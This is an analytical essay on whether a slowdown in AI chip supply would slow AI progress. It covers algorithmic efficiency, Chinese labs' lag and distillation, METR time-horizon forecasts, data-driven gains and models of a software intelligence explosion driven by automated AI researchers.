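Labs have already moved to a new method once, while compute was still growing fast. Since 2024 they have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. Sutskever had heard that companies were using more compute for it than for pre-training. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, built on the same base as its predecessor. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot attributed the new version to using substantially more compute for reinforcement learning, and to changes in its training software that let it use the extra compute reliably. A new method can therefore increase the demand for chips.

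A slowdown in compute would probably push companies more towards new methods, since adding compute would become more expensive. Each discovery would also give its owner a longer lead. If a lab found a method with a compute multiplier of 3 and kept it secret, a rival that started with equal compute could make up the difference in under ten months if its compute grew 4-fold a year, but would need 2.7 years if it grew 1.5-fold a year.

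In practice, rivals can copy an idea much sooner than that. Google researchers published the transformer openly, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Secrecy hasn't slowed copying much. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1-preview, its first reasoning model, yet Raschka finds that China's DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out in January 2025. That is exactly how long o1-preview had been out, since its release in September 2024.

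Sutskever expects something similar after the next breakthrough. Competitors wouldn't learn how it works from its release, but they would see that something different is possible and try to work it out. On this evidence, finding a method first gives a company a public lead of a few months, plus however long it used the method internally. The reasoning models were the kind of new direction he has in mind and didn't give a longer lead, though a method that is much harder to reconstruct could.

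### Laboratories with less compute

Chinese developers are the closest thing to a natural experiment, because they have far less compute than their American rivals. If compute alone decided progress, Chinese models should be far behind American ones.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips. This suggests that owning a lot of compute isn't enough to catch up, though Amazon may have used few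 of its chips on Ergo.

Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that he was surprised the best closed models hadn't pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have. He also finds closed models more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, which suggests the scores understate the gap.

Other measurements support this. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can't easily train for questions they haven't seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to general ability.

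How much of a lab's performance must be credited to better ideas depends heavily on how its lag is measured. Suppose the leaders' effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and a Chinese lab trains its models with a tenth of their compute. If the lab is three months behind, the leaders have 1.9 times as much effective compute, so its methods would have to be more than five times as efficient as theirs. If it is nine months behind, they have 6.4 times as much, and its methods would have to be only about 1.6 times as efficient, so most of the apparent advantage in efficiency disappears if the private tests are right.

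The rest may not come from the Chinese labs' own ideas. A lab that follows others knows roughly what worked for them and doesn't have to run the experiments that failed. Its short lag shows that catching up takes few resources, but it is weak evidence of how many are needed to go first.

Chinese developers also use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This gives them some of the benefit of the compute that went into the stronger model. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation techniques were becoming more sophisticated. OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to stop distillation, with some success. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), their safeguards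 are part of the reason Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5.

Some Chinese companies have more compute than China's share of chips suggests, because they rent advanced US chips in other countries. A US licensing rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases, and expects that to become a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. If its next model came out six months late with the same abilities, and closed models kept improving, it would trail them by about eight months at release instead of about two. Moonshot apparently doesn't expect better ideas to make up for the lost compute.

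There is some evidence that the Chinese labs have good ideas of their own. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion parameters. But fewer parameters don't necessarily mean that Z.ai used less compute to develop it.

The Chinese results show that a lab can stay fairly close to the leaders with much less compute, but they are weak evidence that it could overtake them. The next year should be more informative, because distillation and rented chips are both becoming harder to use. If the lag stays at three or four months, the Chinese labs' own methods probably matter more than the rival explanations imply. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell whether the limits on distillation or on rented chips hurt them more.

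### Finding an idea and knowing that it works

The main objection to Sutskever's examples is that they include only the compute used to discover an idea, not the compute used to confirm it. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard design only after people had validated it with more and more compute. He asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer without the resources of a leading lab. Sutskever agreed with Patel's account of the transformer's history.

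Suppose a lab tests 50 ideas, each with a thousandth of the compute of its final training run. Together these tests use 5% of the compute of the final run. Ten of the ideas look promising, so the lab tests each of them again with a tenth of the final run's compute. This second round uses as much compute as the final run, or 20 times as much as the first round.

The GPU counts are misleading in other ways. AlexNet was one of the largest networks of its day, so training it on two GPUs tested the idea close to the 2012 frontier. Reasoning models start from a large pre-trained model, and the compute counted for the new idea leaves out the compute used for pre-training. The examples are also all successes. Plenty of ideas may have worked on two GPUs and failed on two thousand, and some improvements show their full value only in large runs.

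Sutskever's reply was that a lab doing something truly different doesn't need the largest possible scale to prove it. This is plausible when the effect is big. If a new method let models learn from a tenth as many examples, researchers would notice in small runs and have good reason to pay for a larger one. A 10% reduction would be much easier to mistake for noise, and it could disappear at scale. His view is more convincing for rare breakthroughs than for the small improvements labs make all the time.

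SSI's history so far fits both sides. When the Nvidia deal was announced, Sutskever said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up" and that a big computer would let it do so, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). If he is right about the research, SSI found something valuable with modest compute but still wanted ten times as much compute for the next stage. By then the company had raised more than $7 billion and released no notable models or papers. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close. Until SSI releases one, outsiders can't check whether its ideas work at any scale.

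## The view that algorithmic progress slows along with compute

Researchers need chips to test ideas, so a shortage of compute could slow the search for better methods as well as the growth of training runs. In the 12-fold example, algorithmic efficiency keeps growing 3-fold a year even after annual growth in training compute falls from 4-fold to 1.5-fold, so effective compute still grows 4.5-fold. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to growth in compute, effective compute grows only about 2.1-fold a year.

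Two separate arguments lead to this view. The first is that researchers learn what works by running experiments, so they discover less when experiment compute grows more slowly. The second is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs, so some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may have come from a few old ideas that became more valuable as runs grew.

### How a slowdown in chips reaches algorithms

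In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker work out the argument about discovery for one measure of ability, the *time horizon*. This is the length of software task, in hours of human work, that an AI system completes half the time. The longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady exponential rate. The derivation links the two in four steps. (A growth rate here is the rate of change of a logarithm, so the growth rates of two multiplied quantities add.)

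1. Time horizon depends only on effective compute, *C* × *A*, whose growth rate is *g*<sub>C</sub> + *g*<sub>A</sub>.
2. Algorithmic efficiency follows Jones's law, with experiment compute *E* as the only research input, so *g*<sub>A</sub> = δ*E*^λ*A*^(−β).
3. That rate falls when *A*^β rises faster than *E*^λ and climbs when it rises more slowly, so *g*<sub>A</sub> settles at (λ/β)*g*<sub>E</sub>.
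4. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, both grow at the same rate *g*. Effective compute then grows at (1 + λ/β)*g*.

Time horizon *Y* therefore grows at the rate

$$g_Y = \varepsilon \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

where ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates, so ε must have been constant too. Everything that multiplies *g* is then fixed, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. The paper's estimate of ε is 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute, with unchanged methods, makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

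In the 12-fold example, *A* grew 79% as fast as *C* in logarithms (log 3 / log 4). If that ratio holds when compute growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, *A* grows 1.5^0.79 ≈ 1.4-fold and effective compute about 2.1-fold. A gain that used to take one year then takes almost three and a half, compared with twenty months if algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year. Growth accounting would still attribute 44% of progress to algorithms.

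But effective compute would grow 2.1-fold a year only once algorithmic progress had fully adjusted to the slower growth in compute. The paper treats this adjustment as taking on the order of months, which is reasonable while compute grows 4-fold a year, but it takes longer at 1.5-fold. Even if researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), which makes the adjustment fastest, *A* would rise 5.8-fold in the first three years of the example, compared with 2.6-fold if its growth slowed at once and 27-fold if it never slowed. Effective compute would grow about 2.7-fold a year over that period, so if compute growth slowed in 2028, algorithmic progress would still be slowing in 2031.

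### The test and the forecast

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether ε is constant. Each family has models of several sizes, which were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If ε is constant, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. They measured Llama's time horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from benchmark scores.

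The lines were fairly straight. After allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained most of the remaining variation among 30 data points (an R² of 0.906). The lines levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size differed between models. Correcting for that raised the R² to 0.949.

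The result supports the link between effective compute and time horizon over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though only in two families. It doesn't test the disputed step, in which experiment compute determines how fast algorithms improve. Methods don't vary within a family, so the lines would be equally straight if good ideas needed no experiments.

The paper's forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in 2025. Projected spending stays close to the old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. On these projections, AI systems would first complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone arrives seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the levelling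 off in the test is real, the delays are longer still, and the one-week milestone arrives seven years late rather than two.

### Adding researchers

An appendix to the paper relaxes the assumption that experiment compute is the only research input. It combines compute with human labour in the Cobb-Douglas form, with a weight of 0.67 on labour (an estimate for OpenAI) and staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because slower compute growth still directly slows the growth of training runs, and because staff numbers weren't growing very fast.

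Labour matters more in the 12-fold example, where the slowdown is sharper. With the same weight and staff growth, *A* would settle at 1.9-fold growth a year and effective compute at 2.8-fold.

The 1.6-fold figure counts only people. To keep *A* growing 3-fold a year through the slowdown, research labour would have to grow 2.6-fold a year, which AI systems that do research could plausibly supply. But if labour's weight is 0.25, which is within the range METR uses, research labour would have to grow about 30-fold a year. As the paper acknowledges, the main model assumes that AI systems won't make up the shortfall, so its forecast isn't evidence that they won't.

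### Time horizons since the forecast

Time horizons have grown much faster than the forecast allowed, even in its version without a slowdown. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023, compared with 196 days since 2019. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that the old trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. METR published new measurements on November 20 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was 3.6 months.

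A month of work is only two doublings beyond a week. At the recent pace, models would be able to do month-long tasks around mid-2027. If the growth rate of their time horizon halved now, they would still reach that point in early 2028, five years before the forecast date.

This counts against strict proportionality. A doubling of time horizons every 3.6 months is about 10-fold growth a year, up from 3.3-fold on the old trend. OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate until 2025, so strict proportionality implies that compute should now be growing about 10-fold a year too. Epoch AI puts growth in compute spending at 3-fold a year for OpenAI and 4-fold for Anthropic. Allowing for the falling price of computation, that is perhaps 4- to 6-fold growth in compute, and some of that compute is used to serve customers. This evidence doesn't refute the claim about slowdowns, because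 the large slowdown in the forecast doesn't begin until about 2028.

So something other than the quantity of compute sped up. The obvious candidate is reinforcement learning, which companies expanded from a small base after 2024. They could increase the compute they used for it much faster than their total compute, but only until it made up a large share of the total. If that explains the acceleration, growth in time horizons should slow again once reinforcement learning reaches that share. It hadn't slowed by November 2026.

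Measurement problems probably explain only a little of the gap. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

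*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the theory. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so ε can't have the same value in both ranges. This difference could explain some of the fast growth when models had short time horizons, but not the rise from five hours to a working week during 2026.

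METR's tasks are also easier to check than most research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons at 80% reliability with what OpenAI and Google report from their own work, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). An AI system that passes the one-month mark on METR's tasks may still be far from doing a month of a researcher's job.

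### Improvements that grow with the size of the run

The argument about payoff starts from Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, which implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions that account for this gain.

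They began with *ablations*, experiments that replace one component of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same prediction error. They tested a small transformer's activation function, method of encoding word order, normalisation, learning-rate schedule and optimiser. Most of the newer versions saved less than half the compute. All of them combined with the transformer design gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

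Published estimates for inventions the researchers didn't test add factors of about 3 for better datasets, 1.6 for better ways of splitting up text and 2 for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Together with the tested inventions, these explain a gain of about 76-fold, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the transformers' advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with roughly 30 times that amount. An early transformer without the later refinements improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one, so the refinements seem to help about as much at any size.

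Extending the fitted curves to 2023 levels of compute gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to the transformer. Rebalancing model size against data, which also helps more in larger runs, contributes another 3.7-fold. The other changes counted in the study multiply the gain by only 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a log scale. The remaining 6.5-fold gap to 22,000 could come from data, from inventions the study left out, or from errors in the curves.

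If this is right, past growth in compute produced much of the measured algorithmic progress. A lab that trained the same transformer in ever larger runs would seem to make steady progress relative to LSTMs even if it invented nothing. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at 2-fold. We therefore can't infer from the 22,000-fold gain how fast methods will improve on today's.

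Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the results to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency would have grown at constant compute. If every run had used 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, growing 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Nearly all of the remaining growth comes from a single change, the switch to the transformer.

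### Extrapolating from very small models

The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. GLM-5.4, the Chinese model from late November, has about 26,000 times as many parameters as that transformer. Epoch AI points out that the study extrapolates its curves to about five orders of magnitude more compute than the experiments used.

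Small errors in slope matter a lot over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The first version of the paper estimated the gain at 6,930-fold, twice the current figure. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the totals.

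Another problem with the LSTM baseline is that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. With equal effort, an LSTM might scale better, and the gap would widen less. The study also stops in 2023 and measures only how well models predict text, so it omits reinforcement learning.

Some of the omissions suggest that algorithmic progress depends more on scale than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. They treat the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites later work in which it grows with compute and reaches 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP. Forethought also thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before it can learn from rewards, though no one has measured this effect cleanly.

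### Measuring from one year to the next

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that many algorithmic improvements depend on scale but thinks this distorts estimates of the *returns to research* very little. The returns to research are the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Forecasts of runaway progress at constant compute depend on this ratio, so they start from too high an estimate if past growth in compute inflated the measured efficiency gains.

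The size of the error depends on how much compute grew between the discovery of a method and the measurement of its value. Judging the transformer by its advantage in 2023 includes years of growth in compute. Davidson guesses that AI companies instead compare this year's methods with last year's, and he illustrates the difference with invented numbers:

- A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP, and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods seem to be about 3 times as efficient.
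- The company then trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. Matching that model with 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so at constant compute the gain is 2.5-fold.

On these figures, holding compute constant reduces a year's gain from about 3-fold to 2.5-fold, or by about a sixth on a log scale. The first figure is 3.3-fold before rounding, which makes the reduction closer to a quarter.

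Davidson's numbers are invented, but Gundlach and colleagues' curves allow a rough check. Tripling compute multiplies the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 1.5 in their fits, and the new methods' advantage by about 1.3 in Davidson's example. The transformer is the most scale-dependent change in their study, and a typical year's improvements should depend less on scale, so his example isn't obviously too favourable to his case.

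Davidson's guess about how companies measure progress is harder to check. The best-known public estimate, by Ho and colleagues, covers more than a decade of models and could be much more inflated. Davidson asks companies to publish the constant-compute comparison, which would need only one extra training run at the previous year's scale.

Applied to the 12-fold example, the competing assumptions give very different results. The table shows what happens when growth in compute falls from 4-fold to 1.5-fold a year, once algorithms have fully adjusted:

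| What determines algorithmic progress | Growth in *A* per year | Growth in effective compute | Time for a 12-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that slows with compute | 3× | 4.5× | 20 months |
| Partly scale, as in Davidson's example | 2.6× | 4× | 22 months |
| Experiment compute and human researchers | 1.9× | 2.8× | 29 months |
| Experiment compute alone | 1.4× | 2.1× | 41 months |

The second row assumes that *A* grows 2.5-fold when compute is constant and 3-fold when compute grows 4-fold. If Davidson is right about payoff, the case for a large slowdown in algorithmic progress has to rest on experiments.

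### Finding methods that only work at scale

Scale-dependent methods also require larger experiments, because small tests can miss their benefits. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to the transformer that saves memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, so its value wasn't obvious. It became important once models grew. A lab whose compute stopped growing might reject a similar method without ever discovering its value at larger scale.

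Small tests can also overstate how well a change works. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many changes look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

Davidson had objected to an earlier form of this argument, saying that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that algorithmic progress didn't slow as frontier-sized runs became rarer. Josephson replies that small experiments have themselves grown. An experiment on a few hundred H100s is small next to a frontier run, but it uses far more compute than anyone could have used for it a few years earlier. If that growth explains why progress continued, labs with a fixed stock of chips could keep testing at today's scale but would lose the benefit of ever larger tests.

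DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, shows how much a developer can achieve without the most compute. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful H100s. But Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most, including mixture-of-experts, work best at scale. The run was also small only in comparison with those of the largest American companies.

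Forethought adds a reason progress could be faster. If each level of compute makes a new set of methods worthwhile, labs may not yet have explored the methods that today's compute makes worthwhile. Researchers could keep finding improvements among them for some time after compute stopped growing. They can't tell from the record of earlier, smaller runs how many such improvements there are.

### Progress from data

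Better architectures and training methods don't seem to explain all of the recent gains. At Epoch's best guess of 10-fold a year, models would have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two have broadly similar designs. The usual explanation for the rest is better training data. As evidence, Millidge (2025) notes in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that two data-labeling firms, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, mostly from the big labs.

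Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, better data accounted for about two thirds of the combined gain. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so newer data helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

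This is consistent with the finding that two scale-dependent changes explain 88% of progress. Gundlach and colleagues measured prediction error on a fixed body of text, a measure that can't capture improvements in the training text, and they left data out of their total. The switch from LSTMs to transformers also came before 2019, so Patel and Han's comparison doesn't include it.

Multiplying the two factors gives a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year at fixed compute. Forethought's constant-compute estimate was also 1.9-fold, though it covers different years and uses a different measure of performance. Both are well below the 3-fold a year in the 12-fold example, which fits the view that growing compute contributed to the measured progress. But both figures come from small models and public methods, and the leading labs keep their best methods and data secret.

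The result implies that the "ideas" in this dispute include better ways to collect and filter training data. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that enough users of the forum Reddit had recommended. By 2025 developers collected text from the whole internet and trained separate models to predict which pages would improve performance. Such progress depends less on rare insight than inventing the transformer did, and more on many people or AI systems trying different ways to collect and filter text and checking which work. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who thinks automated researchers could do much of this work by running such tests.

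Data gains may also depend less on growing compute. Small models have little capacity, so developers have to choose training text carefully, while very large models can train on a lot of poor text without much harm. Forethought cites a study that found filtering helped at small scale but became useless with enough compute. If training runs stopped growing, improvements in filtering would at least keep their current value. But the gains from filtering a fixed supply of text are limited. Once they run out, further data gains would depend on synthetic data, which takes compute to produce, and Patel and Han did not test how well it works.

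Their result also understates the role of model research in the years when compute grew quickly. They argue that this research mainly served to make larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting models into the memory of many chips. That work is very valuable to a company about to train with ten times more compute, and much less so to one whose compute has stopped growing. A slowdown would therefore probably move researchers towards data and towards methods that help at the current scale, where there may be plenty left to find.

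## The view that automated researchers will make ideas abundant

If many improvements remain at today's scale, AI systems might find most of them. A company that had automated its research could have a huge number of AI researchers work on better methods, and each better method would let the same chips run more researchers, or more capable ones. Ideas would then stop being scarce, and a slowdown in chips might matter much less. In the extreme case, called a *software intelligence explosion*, AI progress would keep accelerating because AI improves its own software, even while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

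### How the feedback loop works

The number of automated researchers could be very large because training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first automated researchers might be much less productive than human experts. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand experts.

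Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose one AI researcher does one unit of research a month, and doubling the software's efficiency takes two units, or two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three units, they finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six units, they need three months, and progress slows down. So progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

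Jones's law of idea production gives the same condition, with research input *R* split into labour *L* and experiment compute *K*:

1. Algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate δ*R*^λ*A*^(−β), where *R* = *L*^(1−γ)*K*^γ.
2. Experiment compute is fixed, so the growth rate changes only with *L*^(λ(1−γ))*A*^(−β).
3. Once AI does all the research, labour rises in proportion to efficiency. Replacing *L* with *A* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ(1−γ)−β).
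4. Growth therefore speeds up as *A* rises if λ(1−γ) is greater than β.

Dividing both sides by β gives the threshold:

$$r = \frac{\lambda(1-\gamma)}{\beta} > 1$$

This *r* is the returns to research, with labour as the input. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far, so researchers can try to estimate it from years when people did the work. In Forethought's example, the first doubling after full automation takes a month:

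| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.7 | 30 days | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 | 300 days |
| *r* = 3 | 30 days | 19 | 12 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 73 days |

Even the slower case brings a 32-fold improvement in under a year. In the faster case, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within three months, which is impossible because there must be some limit to how much software can improve on a fixed set of chips. The example also ignores duplicated work, which would make both the slowdown and the acceleration more gradual.

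### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast an algorithm has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Epoch AI's central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

None of these fields is AI research as a whole. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the computer vision figure and makes five corrections:

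| Correction | Change | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate, computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Further gains come from improvements made after pre-training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
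| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first correction is a rough compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without it, the remaining steps give an *r* of about 0.6, which is too low for an explosion. But the correction for hardware scale might be too large. It cuts *r* by 44%, while Davidson's later example of scale-dependence would justify a cut of about a quarter, leaving a final *r* of about 1.6. Changing a single judgement can therefore move the estimate well below the threshold or well above it.

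The raw data are weak too. Counts of papers or researchers measure research input poorly, because methods spread between fields and from universities to companies. A company's staff count, for example, leaves out the outside researchers whose published work it used. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

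### Forethought's simulations

Forethought's simulation starts when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This increases research labour 900-fold. Compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or to understand the results. The simulation then runs many times, each time drawing four uncertain quantities at random:

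| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress from doubling parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900-fold because the AI researchers partly duplicate each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. Several rough methods, including surveys of AI researchers, gave estimates between 5- and 28-fold for AI of about this ability. Forethought chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements. The estimate of the room for improvement is even more speculative, since it depends on how efficiently the human brain learns and on guesses about how far the brain is from the best possible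 learner.

Forethought concludes that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing at least three years of total AI progress, measured at recent rates, into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing at least ten. Forethought assumes that software supplied half of recent progress, so three years of total progress take six years' worth of software progress.

Most of this forecast comes from the initial speed-up. If software progress became six times faster and stayed at that pace, the three years of total progress would happen within one year. Ten years of progress would require a 20-fold speed-up. In Forethought's range for the initial speed-up, 60% of draws exceed six and 17% exceed 20. The full simulation, which includes the feedback loop, gives 57% and 18%. The feedback loop changes the one-year results little because progress slows down in the many runs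 where *r* is below 1, and these roughly cancel the runs where it accelerates.

Even with *r* at its median of 1.2, progress accelerates only slightly. If software had no limit, it would have to double 20 times for the pace of progress to double. In the simulation, *r* also falls as software improves, and drops below 1 after software covers a sixth of the distance to its limits. The forecast of three years' progress in one could therefore hold even if *r* didn't exceed 1. It depends mainly on the assumption that 900 times the research labour would make software progress at least six times faster on the same chips, which people who expect a compute bottleneck doubt.

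Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. Fitting three years of progress into four months requires an 18-fold increase in pace. Only 21% of draws start that fast, but the simulated chance of achieving this is about 40% because progress can speed up along the way.

Another objection is that each new generation of AI takes months to train. Forethought replies that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model more capable. Including this trade-off in the simulation barely changes the results.

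### How strong the loop is now

Forethought's simulation describes what happens after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while people still do much of the work. In their loop, research improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Progress accelerates without extra people or chips if the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1.

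They put the first link at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly 3-fold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Doubling training compute raises the score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. Research inputs must therefore double to raise the score by 4.5 points, or grow by about 15% per point.

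So far, total research effort seems to have risen by less than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic had in February 2025, when AI made little measurable difference to engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to 9% per point. At 15% per point, the speed-up would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Total research effort also rises by less than the speed of people's work, because research needs compute as well.

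But the gain per point is probably increasing, because an AI system that can finish a research task is much more useful than one that can only help with it. In METR's summary of the paper, Cunningham and colleagues write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and that none of the evidence for a particular bottleneck is overwhelming. It would help to know how much companies spend on running AI for research, but they don't publish this.

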